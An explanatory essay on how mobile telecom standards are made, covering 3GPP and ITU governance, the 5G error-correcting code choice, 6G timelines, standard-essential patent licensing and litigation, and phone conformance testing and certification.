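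The ITU and 3GPP influence each other's work. 3GPP finished its first study of what 6G radio should do in June 2026, and followed the ITU's framework in doing so. According to Microwave Journal, the same study also helps 3GPP decide what to propose for the ITU's performance requirements. So companies help write the requirements that their own technology will have to meet. This is useful because governments acting alone might demand something that nobody can build, but it makes the ITU's assessment a weak check on the industry.

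A technology can win ITU approval and still fail in the market. In 2007 the ITU admitted WiMAX to the 3G family, which made it eligible for 3G spectrum in many countries, but it still lost to LTE. The ITU also receives only part of the system's design. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) notes that 3GPP chose not to send it the architecture of the 5G core network.

Governments still gain from the division of labour because they keep their say over spectrum and the purpose of each mobile generation without having to vote on thousands of engineering details. When the ITU tried to settle one global design for 3G, the talks turned into a trade dispute between the United States and the European Union.

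### Choosing the codes for 5G

In 2016, 3GPP had to choose how 5G would correct errors. Noise changes some of the bits in any radio transmission, so the transmitter adds extra bits that let the receiver recover the originals. A crude method is to send every bit three times and have the receiver take the majority. If 1 arrives as 1, 0, 1, the receiver still reads it correctly, but the message takes three times as long to send. Better codes need far fewer extra bits, and the best come close to Shannon's limit.

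3G and 4G had used turbo codes for data, and some companies wanted to keep them. Qualcomm and Samsung were among those that favoured low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which the American engineer Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s. An LDPC code requires the bits to pass many checks. One check might require that bits 3, 17 and 42 add up to an even number. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong. Each check involves only a few bits, so a chip can run many at the same time, which suits the very high data rates promised for 5G.

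Huawei was the leading supporter of polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published in 2009. A polar code combines the bits so that some positions become very reliable and others nearly useless. The transmitter puts the message in the reliable positions and fills the rest with values the receiver already knows. With a suitable decoder, polar codes do particularly well on short messages.

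In October the working group chose LDPC for long blocks of data. In November it extended LDPC to short blocks and chose polar codes for control signals, the brief instructions that tell a phone when to transmit and on which frequencies.

The split had a sound technical basis, because data arrives in large blocks at high speed, while control messages may be only a few dozen bits long. It was also a good compromise, because both camps got part of the standard and with it a claim to royalties from every 5G phone. Patents give companies another reason to fight over details that customers don't notice. The drawback was that each phone needs two kinds of decoder, though 4G phones had also used different codes for data and control.

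According to Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*, 3GPP agreed in 2026 to reuse most of the 5G codes in 6G, with some improvements. A company that gets its technology into one generation of the standard therefore has a good chance of keeping it in the next, which helps explain why the 2016 argument was so fierce.

### Who has the most influence?

Large companies supply most of the people. More than 590 delegates attended the June 2026 plenaries in Singapore. Intel's Puneet Jain then chaired the services and system group, and Juan Montojo, a Qualcomm engineer, was rapporteur for the work on AI in the radio link, responsible for keeping it on course. Fifty-six companies co-signed the first formal 6G radio study, according to Converge Digest's *3GPP Approves 6G Study Item, Advancing Global Standardization Efforts*. These figures show who attends and how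 many companies backed a proposal before anyone voted on it. They are little evidence of whose ideas survive, because a company may submit hundreds of contributions that change nothing, or get what it wants through one private conversation.

The voting and leadership rules show that members worry about one company or region gaining too much control. A corporate group could collect many votes by enrolling its subsidiaries, so each group is capped at 16. The chair and vice-chairs of a group should come from different regions and different companies if enough candidates stand. If a working group has had more than one leader from the same regional body for four years in a row, it must normally have no more than one leader from that body for the next four. None of these rules limits how many engineers a company has.

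TeleSemana's *La 6G entra en la hora de las decisiones* (2026) argues on behalf of operators that companies with large research departments shape the options because 3GPP works from technical contributions, even though an operator may know exactly what it can afford to build. The article adds that operators, chip makers and others also take part in 3GPP and most decisions are made by consensus, so it does not belong to the manufacturers. Operators have responded by pooling their views in their own alliance, NGMN, which lobbies 3GPP before important meetings.

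Organisations without a product to sell find it harder to take part. Lipford's *3GPP completes Release 19, while progress begins on 6G work* describes how an American government agency, the First Responder Network Authority, sent staff to the December 2025 plenaries to represent the emergency services. So 3GPP can accommodate a public interest backed by a budget and engineers. A consumer or privacy group could in principle join through a regional body, but it would have to follow highly technical work across several continents. According to 3GPP's calendar, an engineer who attended both the radio working groups and the plenaries in late 2026 would have gone to Maastricht in August, Madrid in September, South Korea in October, Calgary in November and Boston in December.

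Members who can't travel may ask others to present their views. In exceptional cases they may ask the chair to introduce their documents, but the chair can refuse. Hayes says in *Procedures for the New Age* that electronic voting has made voting easier, since members once had to vote in person or give a proxy to someone at the meeting. But the rules still favour voting face to face, on the theory that people in the same room are more likely to compromise. That is probably true, but voting face to face also favours companies that can afford the flights.

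The defence of the system is that writing a standard takes expertise. The companies that build the equipment know what will work, and they bear much of the loss if it doesn't. This is a strong argument for letting them choose an error-correcting code. It is weaker for choices that affect people outside the industry, such as how easily a network can track its users, because the companies do not bear the consequences.

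### The road to 6G

In December 2023 all seven partners, including the Chinese and American bodies, committed to writing the 6G specifications together in a joint statement published by 3GPP (2023). At its Singapore meetings in June 2026, 3GPP settled the timetable for Release 21, the first release to contain 6G. Qualcomm (2026) lists the main dates for the radio part, and Ericsson expects the first commercial networks in 2030.

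| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Plenary approves the scope of 6G radio |
| September 2028 | Freeze of the radio signals |
| December 2028 | Freeze of the protocols |
| March 2029 | Final freeze of message formats |

Much of the 6G design follows 5G. The signals use the same basic waveform and a very similar transmission structure, but a 6G channel can be up to 400 megahertz wide, compared with a maximum of 100 for 5G's mid-band channels.

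The hard question has been how operators should move from one generation to the next. Most early 5G networks relied on a 4G core network, and phones connected to both generations at once. Ericsson now calls this a mistake because it delayed features that needed a 5G core. NGMN's *6G Architecture and Migration Options* (2026) says that too many migration options slowed 5G down, split the market and led to partial solutions that later needed expensive upgrades.

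3GPP's starting point is therefore a 6G network that works without help from 5G. Operators would avoid clearing whole bands for 6G by letting 5G and 6G phones share the same frequencies, with the base station dividing capacity between them from moment to moment. NGMN supports this method and wants anyone proposing an additional route to show that the route meets a need sharing can't, and that the benefit justifies the complexity. Open questions about sharing include how much capacity it wastes and whether operators would have to replace hardware.

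3GPP's members have promised to keep 6G lean. Before the June plenary, 6GWorld's *6G in Dalian* asked whether they would keep that promise when it meant rejecting a company's favourite design. The result was mixed. The plenary chose one way for the base station to exchange signals with the core network for ordinary connections, but it allowed two ways to build the base station. It did not decide on migration, although Vodafone warned that delay would make a September decision harder.

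3GPP's September meeting also ended without agreement. *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo* (Muñoz, 2026) reported that European manufacturers and Huawei were on opposite sides, and that 3GPP had kept several alternatives open and postponed the choice to its Boston meeting, due to start on 7 December. The delay has not so far affected the 2030 launch. NGMN had issued new guidance a few days before the September meeting, and *NGMN定调：MRSS是5G向6G演进的首选方案* (C114, 2026) presents spectrum sharing as the operators' preferred route from 5G to 6G.

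In October, Tomás (2026) reported in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says* that the analyst firm Téral sees a risk that 6G will fragment over spectrum and network design. A split like the one over 3G looks unlikely while all the main companies work on the same radio design in the same organisation. A more probable failure is a single standard with too many options. Because 59 votes in 200 are enough to block a proposal, it is often easier to include a rival's design than to defeat it, and operators then pay to build, test and maintain the result.

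## Why do competitors license their patents to one another?

The companies that fought over 5G's error-correcting codes wanted royalties as well as good engineering. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention in one country, usually for up to 20 years. A standard-essential patent covers something that every product following the standard has to do, so a manufacturer can't design around it. Huawei, Samsung and Apple all sell phones that use each other's essential patents, and any of them could ask a court to block sales of a rival's phones. They sometimes do, but most of these disputes end in a licence.

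### Two ways to overcharge

Before a standard is fixed, a patented method competes with alternatives. If it saves ten cents a phone compared with the next best method, nobody would pay more than ten cents a phone for it. Once the standard requires the method and manufacturers have designed chips around it, switching might cost them five dollars a phone. The patent owner can then demand almost that much, which economists call hold-up.

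*Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) compares the royalties patent owners can charge with a benchmark. The benchmark is the invention's value over the next best alternative, multiplied by the probability that the patent is valid and infringed and by the share of the gain the owner would win in ordinary bargaining. If that probability and share are both one half, the benchmark for an invention worth ten cents more than the alternative is 2.5 cents. An injunction, a court order to stop selling, covers the whole phone, so the threat of one can push the royalty far above the benchmark. The excess is greatest for weak patents on minor features. Apple, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, which had an interest in lower royalties, were among the companies that funded the research (Lemley and Shapiro, 2006).

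A second problem, royalty stacking, arises when many patent owners each charge for the same product. The French economist Augustin Cournot worked out the mathematics in 1838. Suppose phones cost nothing to make and sell for the total of the royalties. Suppose also that sales equal 1 minus the price, so nobody buys at a price of 1. If the other owners' royalties add up to R, an owner that charges p earns p(1 − R − p), which is largest when p = (1 − R)/2. When n identical owners choose their royalties this way, each charges 1/(n + 1).

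With four owners, each charges 0.2, so a phone costs 0.8, sales are 0.2 and the owners together earn 0.16. Each owner ignores the sales that the other three lose because of its royalty. If they set a single price together, they would charge 0.5 and sell 0.5, so buyers would pay less and the owners would earn more, 0.25 in total.

The model predicts that adding patent owners pushes the price towards the point where nobody buys. Dozens of companies own essential mobile patents, yet people buy more than a billion phones a year. *An estimate of the average cumulative royalty yield in the world mobile phone industry* (Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki, 2018) puts royalties at about 3.4 per cent of the value of phones sold in 2016. This estimate excludes payments in kind between companies, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to be close to the model's prediction.

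One reason for the gap is that manufacturers can fight weak patents in court. When a large owner lowers its royalty, each phone sale becomes more profitable, so the manufacturer has more to gain from challenging the other owners' patents. Those owners may then lower their royalties too, which gives the large owner a reason to keep its own royalty moderate. The industry also has rules and contracts designed to prevent the result that Cournot's model predicts.

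### Disclosure and the FRAND promise

ETSI, the European standards body in 3GPP, has the most important of these rules. Its members agreed on them around 1994, after more than five years of intensive discussion (ETSI, 2004).

A member must tell ETSI in good time if it knows that one of its patents might be essential to a standard, but it has no duty to search its own files. ETSI then asks the owner to promise in writing, within three months, to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. ETSI (2009) requires the promise to be irrevocable, though the owner may make it conditional on licensees offering their own patents in return. Under the rules in ETSI (2022), the promise also binds anyone who later buys the patent. If an owner refuses, the engineers can look for another method while there is still time to change the standard.

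ETSI doesn't define a fair price. It treats licence terms as a commercial matter that companies must settle elsewhere. This made the policy possible, because companies that would never have agreed on a royalty could all promise reasonable terms. But it left the hardest question, what price is fair, to negotiators and judges.

### How many declared patents are essential?

The disclosure rules encourage companies to declare too many patents. A company may later be unable to enforce an essential patent it didn't declare, but it faces no penalty for declaring an irrelevant one. JD Supra's *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs* explains that ETSI's form is over-inclusive by design, because the owner promises to license the patent only to the extent that it turns out to be essential. Companies also file declarations before the standard is finished, and the final text may omit their invention.

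David Goodman and Robert Myers measured the effect for 3G in *3G Cellular Standards and Patents* (2005). They grouped nearly 7,800 patents and applications that companies had declared into 887 families, each covering one invention in several countries. Engineers then compared a patent from each family with the specifications and judged about 21 per cent of the families essential or probably essential. In 2017 the European Commission reported that various studies had found shares ranging from 10 to 50 per cent.

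The range is wide partly because whether a patent is essential depends on how one reads its claims, the sentences that define the invention, and two competent engineers may disagree. A study of hundreds of patents also can't examine each one as closely as a court would. Even so, the results show that a raw count of declarations is a poor measure of a company's contribution, though a tempting one because companies often base their royalty demands on their share of the patents.

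### Trading patents and pooling them

Two manufacturers that need each other's patents can sign a cross-licence. Each lets the other use its whole portfolio, and the company with the less valuable portfolio pays the difference. Neither has to work out what each patent is worth. The deal is also fairly stable, because a company that sues its partner can expect to be sued back.

That deterrent fails when the patent owner sells no phones. Optis, an American company that licenses patents, has no phone business for Apple to threaten.

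Patent pools could solve the stacking problem for everyone, but in Cournot's model an owner earns the most by staying out while the others join. The table shows what each of the four owners earns.

| Arrangement | Price | Sales | Each pool member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | 0.040 |
| Three in a pool, one outside | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.037 | 0.111 |
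| All four in a pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 | – |

The outsider benefits from the pool's lower fee and charges as much as the other three together. The three members would do slightly better without a pool. A real owner also has to consider how the pool will divide the money. If it pays by the number of patents, a company that thinks its patents are unusually valuable will prefer to negotiate alone, and a company with good cross-licences may see little reason to join.

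The history of mobile phone patent pools fits this fairly well. A group of companies began planning a 3G patent platform in the late 1990s, but Qualcomm, Nokia, Ericsson and Motorola stayed out of the resulting W-CDMA pool. Two pool administrators, Via and Sisvel, opened 4G pools in 2012, and the first members were mostly telephone operators, research institutes and smaller patent owners. Sisvel has done better in Wi-Fi, where ip fray's *Avanci launches WiFi 6 Vehicle licensing program* (2026) describes it as the only major pool administrator before Avanci's launch.

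Pools have been most successful in cars. Avanci, an American company, opened a 4G programme for carmakers in 2016 at $15 a vehicle. According to IPWatchdog's *Avanci’s new 5G Vehicle Program* (2023), the programme started with seven licensors, who held less than 30 per cent of the declared patents. Avanci later raised the price to $20. Its 5G programme opened in August 2023 at $29 a vehicle, rising to $32 for carmakers that signed after 16 February 2024. Carmakers pay once per car under both programmes, and the licence lasts for the life of the car. Avanci now counts more than 90 licensors and 175 car brands, with over 325 million vehicles covered.

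The patent pool's members include companies on opposite sides of the trade conflict between the United States and China. *Understanding Participation Trends in the Avani 5G Patent Pool* (Scharfstädt, 2026) lists Huawei, China Mobile and Ericsson among those that had joined by the day the 5G programme opened.

Carmakers have few mobile patents to trade, so cross-licensing was never much of an option, and negotiating with 90 patent owners would be expensive. The price is also easier for them to accept, because a $32 fee is about 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 car but almost 20% of the price of a $170 phone.

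According to the law firm Finnegan (2023), carmakers resisted taking licences before 2022 and wanted their suppliers to obtain them instead. In May 2022 a Munich court ordered Ford to stop selling connected cars in Germany over a patent owned by IP Bridge, an Avanci licensor, and Ford took an Avanci licence within weeks. Almost every carmaker had a 4G licence by the end of that year.

A pool can also harm buyers. If its patents are substitutes for one another, a joint price ends competition between them, as a cartel would. Antitrust authorities therefore check that pools contain only essential patents and leave each owner free to license separately. The US Department of Justice reviewed Avanci's 5G plan on this basis in 2020 and did not oppose it. The ICLE, an American law and economics centre, defends pools in its *Intervener's written case*, arguing that separate licences keep the pool's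 price in check. The MPA, the film studios' association, disagrees in its own *Intervener's written case*, saying that video pools refuse to depart from their published rates and that their members threaten lawsuits.

Both were intervening in a case that Tesla brought over Avanci's 5G price. The UK Supreme Court's *Tesla, Inc and another (Appellants) v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026) records that the platform then had about 65 owners and 170,000 patents, and that courts have recognised that negotiating with every owner separately is impractical. That weakens the argument that separate licences limit the price. In July 2026 the court unanimously allowed Tesla to go to trial, without deciding whether the fee was too high.

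### Courts that set worldwide prices

When negotiations fail, the owner usually sues for an injunction. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the EU's highest court set out steps to stop owners from abusing this power. The owner must first tell the manufacturer which patents it is infringing. If the manufacturer says it wants a FRAND licence, the owner must make a written offer that explains how it calculated the royalty. The manufacturer must reply promptly, with a FRAND counter-offer if it rejects the offer. If the owner rejects that too, the manufacturer must provide security for payment while it keeps using the patents. A court may refuse the injunction if the owner skips its steps, or grant it if the manufacturer stalls.

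These steps govern behaviour but do not set the price. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that English judges could set the terms of a worldwide licence and bar Huawei from selling infringing phones in Britain if it refused those terms. Huawei objected that an English court has no authority over Chinese patents. The court answered that the ETSI promise is a contract, and that companies in this industry normally license whole portfolios worldwide. In a companion case, Britain accounted for about 1 per cent of the relevant Huawei sales, so control over a small market let the court influence royalties on much larger sales abroad.

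Other courts also set prices, using different methods. One is to look at comparable licences signed by similar companies. The other, called top-down, starts with a total royalty for the standard and divides it among the patent owners. In spring 2026, courts in England, Germany and China ruled within two days of each other on what Samsung should pay ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) explains how far apart the rulings were.

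The English judge started from ZTE's 2020 licence with Apple. He adjusted it upwards because American sanctions had put ZTE under financial pressure when it signed, and arrived at $392 million. The Munich court rejected the available licences as comparisons. It assumed that all mobile patents together were worth 8 per cent of an average phone price of $170, or $13.60. It gave ZTE 5.7 per cent of that, about 77 cents a phone. After several adjustments it valued the licence at $640 million, though it considered anything up to $798 million acceptable. It cited no evidence for the 8 per cent, and every later step depends on that figure. The court in Chongqing combined the two methods.

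Judges in one country can disagree almost as much. An English trial judge decided in 2023 that Apple owed Optis $56 million, and the Court of Appeal raised this to $502 million in 2025. At the higher rate, all 4G patents together would cost about $40 a device, according to Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court rejected both calculations and sent the case back for a new one. The new figure will probably fall between the two, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court’s Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026).

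### Orders not to sue

The choice of court can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so each side hurries to the one it prefers. In August 2020, China's Supreme People's Court held that Chinese judges could issue an anti-suit injunction, an order forbidding a patent owner to enforce its rights abroad while a Chinese case continues. The penalty for violating the order was 1 million yuan a day, according to China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU’s Loss Regarding China’s Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025). In a dispute between Xiaomi and the American company InterDigital, a Chinese court forbade InterDigital to seek an injunction or a royalty ruling anywhere else in the world.

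The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The first panel rejected its main argument, holding in effect that WTO patent rules require each state to protect patents only on its own territory. The WTO's permanent appeals body had stopped working years earlier, but China and the EU had agreed to accept arbitration in its place. In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the panel, holding that a state must also not frustrate other members' protection of patents.

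China then said it had withdrawn the policy, citing a notice its top court issued in September 2025. According to EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026), the European Commission is still monitoring China because the policy was never written down. China IPR's *China’s ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports no known new orders since the ruling but leaves open whether compliance is complete. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, objects in *WTO arbitration on China’s standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) that the arbitrators intruded on national autonomy.

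A second EU complaint challenges Chinese courts that set worldwide royalties without both companies' consent, as the Chongqing court did for Oppo and Nokia in 2023. The WTO set up a panel in March 2026, and the case was still pending in October. The EU's position is awkward because German courts, and the Unified Patent Court that many EU states share, will block a company's sales unless it takes a worldwide licence. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* (2026) calls this a back-door way of forcing global terms. It adds that the patent owner arguably consented when it made its promise to ETSI.

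In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would have moved some of the work away from judges by requiring conciliation at the EU's intellectual property office. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it in October. The European Parliament is suing to have the withdrawal annulled.

Britain is still looking for alternatives. Brachmann (2026), in *UK Government to Explore ‘Court-Anchored’ FRAND Determination Proceedings for SEP Infringement Cases*, describes government plans for more transparent licensing and a new procedure for setting rates. WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Court of Appeal also accepted arbitration of worldwide terms when the patent owner asks for it. For now, a company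 that wants a binding rate usually has to choose a national court, and its opponent may already have chosen a different one.

### Who has the upper hand?

Patent owners complain of the opposite of hold-up, which they call "hold-out": manufacturers use the patents for years while disputing every detail. Manufacturers have a reason to delay if losing the dispute only means paying the royalty they already owed. In *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, Sidak (2008) disputed Lemley and Shapiro's finding that injunction threats often inflate royalties, and warned that weakening injunctions could reduce the incentive to invent.

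The judgments in *Optis v Apple* contain evidence of both problems. Qualcomm had Apple "over a barrel", in the court's words, because it refused to supply 5G chips for iPhones about to go on sale unless Apple accepted its licence. That is hold-up, though Qualcomm's leverage came from the chips as well as the patents. Optis had pressed small companies into licences at rates that would put any manufacturer out of business if every patent owner charged those rates. The Supreme Court thought that even Google had paid Optis more than the patents were worth, because fighting would have cost too much.

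But Apple had insisted on negotiating patent by patent, and on basing royalties on the price of a component instead of the phone. The trial judge found that neither demand was FRAND, so the Supreme Court considered most of Apple's licences unreliable evidence of a fair price. It also ruled that the six-year limit on old claims is relevant to calculating back payments. This could make delay more profitable for a company using patents without a licence, since an owner that waits too long to sue may lose payment for the earliest years.

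Small manufacturers are therefore more exposed to hold-up, and the largest ones are better able to hold out. No single rule on injunctions will suit both. If injunctions are easy to get, the owner of a minor patent has power over an entire phone. The English judge in the Samsung case thought that the threat of injunctions had probably raised what Samsung paid Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital. If injunctions are too hard to get, a rich company can use litigation to delay paying royalties, in effect giving itself a cheap loan. American courts have seldom granted injunctions for essential patents since a Supreme Court ruling in 2006, which is one reason patent owners sue in Munich.

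Competitors share technology because they can charge for it, which depends on three conditions. The owner needs a legal right to exclude others, or a rival could copy the method from the published standard without paying. Enough customers must want the product for its sales to cover the licence, as they do for cars, where the licence costs $32 a vehicle. A court must also be able to block sales in a market that the manufacturer needs, because a FRAND promise limits what the owner can demand but gives the manufacturer no reason to pay. If any of these conditions is missing, companies, including AI developers with a new safety method, would need another motive to share what they know.

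## How is a phone shown to meet the standard?

A patent licence lets a manufacturer build a phone to the standard, but operators still want evidence that the phone follows it. A handset that transmits too strongly or mishandles a network's messages can disrupt service for other people. So before a new model goes on sale, its maker puts it through laboratory tests, trials on live networks, industry certification and government approval.

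### From specification to test

3GPP's core specifications define what a phone must do, and separate conformance specifications describe how a laboratory checks it. Each test case gives a purpose, the starting conditions, the steps, and the limits the result must meet.

Radio tests measure physical quantities such as power, while protocol tests check messages. A simulated base station might send the phone a request to prove its identity and check that the right reply arrives before a timer runs out. Engineers write protocol tests in prose, and a team at ETSI then translates them into TTCN-3, a programming language for testing. This lets test equipment from different makers run the same script and return the same kinds of verdict, such as pass, fail or inconclusive.

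The test equipment can be wrong too. Colin Hamling worked on an early simulator for GSM handsets in the 1990s. In *A Foundation for the Future*, a history published by GCF, the industry's main certification body, he recalls that when a phone and the simulator were inconsistent, it was always unclear which one's developers had misread the specification, because there was no reference phone or simulator to check against. The industry now validates test cases on the test equipment before using them for certification.

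The tests also need constant revision. ETSI (2024) lists more than 100 changes to a single 5G test specification from one round of 3GPP meetings in March 2023. Some added tests for new features or frequency bands, and others corrected existing ones.

Certification schemes also generally require laboratories to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Assessors from an accreditation body visit each laboratory and examine its staff's competence, its records and the calibration of its instruments.

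### Measuring 200 milliwatts

One example is the test of maximum transmitting power. A phone that transmits too strongly can interfere with other users, and one that transmits too weakly loses its connection sooner as it moves away from the base station. A phone's maximum power must usually be within 2 decibels of 23 dBm (about 200 milliwatts), which means between 126 and 316 milliwatts. 3GPP's *6.2 Transmitter power* allows 5G phones to be up to 3 decibels below this target in some bands, including the widely used one around 3.5 gigahertz.

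3GPP's *6.2.2 UE Maximum Output Power* gives the 4G procedure. A simulated base station, connected by cable to the phone's antenna socket, repeatedly commands the phone to raise its power. After at least 200 milliseconds, the equipment measures the phone's average power over at least one millisecond. The laboratory repeats this at three frequencies, up to three channel widths and two sizes of transmission, in normal conditions and at four combinations of extreme temperature and voltage. That can mean 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 measurements in one band.

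Every measurement has some error, so the 4G test widens the limits by 0.7 decibels at each end. A phone passes with any reading from 20.3 to 25.7 dBm. When the allowance equals the measurement uncertainty, as it does here, 3GPP's *F.2 Interpretation of measurement results (normative)* calls the principle "Never fail a good DUT" (device under test). When there is no allowance, the principle is called "Shared Risk".

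To see what the allowance does, suppose that errors follow a bell curve and stay within 0.7 decibels 95 per cent of the time. 3GPP's *F.1 Measurement uncertainties and test tolerances for FR1* uses the same 95 per cent confidence level for such figures. The table gives the chance that a single reading exceeds the upper limit.

| Highest reading that passes | Phone really at 24.8 dBm (allowed) | Phone really at 25.4 dBm (too strong) |
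|---|---|---|
| 24.3 dBm (limit tightened) | 8% | 0.1% |
| 25.0 dBm (no allowance) | 71% | 13% |
| 25.7 dBm (full allowance) | 99% | 80% |

With the full allowance, the good phone almost never fails, but the bad one passes four times in five. That is acceptable here because the bad phone transmits only about 10 per cent more power than the rule permits, and a good phone that faced so many measurements without an allowance would probably fail one of them by bad luck. Where the requirement comes from a regulator, 3GPP sometimes sets the allowance to zero. Someone testing for a serious danger, for instance in an AI model, might want the tightened limit, which 3GPP describes but does not use.

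Better instruments reduce both kinds of mistake, but they are not always available. Keysight's *FR1 MUs up to 7.125GHz* (2025), a proposed change to the 5G test specification, lists permitted uncertainties of 0.7 to 1.6 decibels for this test when the phone is connected by cable. The highest 5G bands use tiny antennas built into the radio module, with nowhere to attach a cable, so laboratories have to measure the signal through the air. For those phones, 3GPP's *F.1 Acceptable uncertainty of Test System (normative)* permits an uncertainty of about 4.9 decibels, a factor of three in power.

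### Who certifies the phone?

Until the late 1990s, European governments required type approval, an official check of each phone model before sale that included whether it worked with the network. A new European law then cut the legal requirements to essentials such as safety and avoiding interference. Operators worried that phones would stop working properly across networks. They tried to design a replacement for type approval themselves, found it complicated and expensive, and turned to the manufacturers, some of whom had welcomed the end of the old rules.

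On 24 August 1999, ten operators and eight manufacturers met in London and agreed on the principles of the Global Certification Forum (GCF). Its decisions need a majority of the operators and a majority of the manufacturers. Operators have tended to ask for more tests, while manufacturers have wanted to test only what the specifications explicitly require. The double majority slowed decisions in the early years, but it prevented either side from imposing a test on the other. For 5G, GCF took its conformance tests from the 3GPP group that writes them, according to 3GPP's *5G device certification* (2018).

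To certify a phone, the manufacturer names a qualified assessor, who may be its own employee, to decide which tests apply. A test organisation that GCF recognises runs the tests, and the assessor reviews the results. The manufacturer then files the evidence and declares that the phone meets the criteria. GCF lists the phone and alerts its operators. The manufacturer in effect certifies itself, but a named person is responsible and others can examine the file. GCF also carries out random inspections, according to ITU's *Introduction of Typical global certification system (GCF,PTCRB,CTIA)*.

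Certification also includes field trials on live networks, which Hajo Schulze, a long-serving GCF director, calls "dirty environments" in contrast to the clean signals of a simulator. Trials of the newest features are hard to arrange because networks may not have them yet. Hamling says that testers travelled widely to find a suitable network, and that GCF granted exemptions when they found none. RCR Wireless' *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem* reports the same shortage for early 5G phones.

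North American operators have their own scheme, PTCRB. GCF and PTCRB recognise each other's test data, according to Bureau Veritas' *PTCRB and GCF Testing*. In 2011, as it moved to 4G, Verizon became the first American operator to join GCF. Operators like Verizon had often tested every phone in their own laboratories, whatever tests it had already passed. GCF claims in a sales brochure that certification can cut an operator's internal testing costs by up to 80 per cent. Whatever the exact figure, an operator clearly saves something by not repeating tests.

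No law requires GCF certification, but manufacturers need it to sell phones to GCF's operator members, as CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, explains. Operators could enforce this requirement especially well when they sold most phones themselves. GCF acknowledges that more people now buy phones from shops and websites, which weakens operators' influence, although its membership has kept growing. An operator can still run its own acceptance tests or refuse to connect a model it does not trust.

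### Government approval and foreign laboratories

Governments kept control over interference and safety. In the United States, no one can sell a phone until a private certification body recognised by the FCC approves its laboratory results. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows the official standards can usually declare that its phone complies and apply the CE mark itself. China requires government approval.

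A manufacturer that sells in many countries could pay for much the same tests in each one. Governments reduce this cost through mutual recognition. The United States and the European Union signed an agreement in May 1998 that covered telecommunications equipment and several other products. Each side kept its own rules, but a German laboratory could test a phone against the American requirements and the American authorities would accept the result.

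The difficulty was deciding which foreign laboratories to trust. Each government designated laboratories on its own territory and vouched for their competence to test against the other side's rules, normally based on accreditation. For telecommunications, officials also had a two-year transition period to learn how the other side worked and build confidence in its laboratories. Either side could challenge a laboratory's competence, and a joint committee handled disputes.

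The telecommunications part worked, but the part on electrical safety did not, because the American workplace-safety agency insisted on approving laboratories itself. Both parts belonged to the same agreement, so the treaty alone could not create trust. The regulator responsible for each product also had to be willing to give up some control. In the same year, Asia-Pacific governments made an arrangement that let each of them choose how much control to give up, by accepting either foreign test reports alone or foreign certificates as well. Recognition can also be withdrawn, and the FCC now bars some laboratories that it links to rival governments.

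Regulators also test phones after they go on sale. In September 2023 the French spectrum agency, ANFR, ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12, then three years old. ANFR had measured how much radio energy the body absorbs when someone holds the phone or carries it in a trouser pocket, and found 5.74 watts per kilogram against a limit of 4. Apple said the phone had passed other tests and blamed the French test method, but it issued a software update that satisfied the agency. Although the limit was a specific number, the result depended on how the laboratory set up the test.

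### What the tests miss

A conformance test shows only that a product meets the text of the standard under the test conditions. A cabled power test, for example, bypasses the antenna. In 2010, owners of Apple's iPhone 4 found that it could lose much of its signal when a hand covered a gap in its metal frame. GCF began to include antenna performance the following year, but the measurement was optional for certification.

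Two products can both conform to a standard and still fail to work together, because their makers chose different options or interpreted an unclear sentence differently. *Teaching Telecommunication Standards* (Gelonch, Marojevic and Gomez, 2017) explains that some of this freedom is deliberate, because companies want room to compete.

Networks also change after a phone has passed its tests. In 2025, Australian operators found that about 70 older Samsung models could fail to reach the emergency number when only Vodafone's network was in range. The phones were still set to look for Vodafone's 3G network, which had closed. Laboratory tests would probably have missed this fault when the phones were new, because the 3G network was still running. TPG Telecom, which runs Vodafone's network, said a customer in Sydney died in November after an emergency call from a Samsung phone with outdated software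 failed to connect. Australian rules required operators to cut off affected phones that their owners did not update or replace.

Security means that the product withstands deliberate attack. Conformance tests mostly send a phone the messages a working network would send and check for the expected answer, so they can miss flaws that an attacker exploits with messages the designers never expected. In March 2023, Google's security researchers reported 18 flaws in Samsung modems, the chips that connect a phone to the network. Four of them let an attacker who knew only the victim's phone number take control of the modem over the internet. Google's own Pixel 6 and 7 were among the affected phones, even though they connected to networks normally.

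### Auditing the manufacturer

Flaws in network equipment can affect far more people. On 6 December 2018, a digital certificate in Ericsson's software expired, and around 30 million people who used O2's network in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. An ordinary test a month earlier would have found the equipment working normally. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to ask how Ericsson tracked its certificates.

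The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) addresses questions of this sort. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, developed it with 3GPP and runs it. According to GSMA's *FS.15* (2019), the group that developed it included operators, equipment makers, auditors and test laboratories, so the companies being examined helped write the rules.

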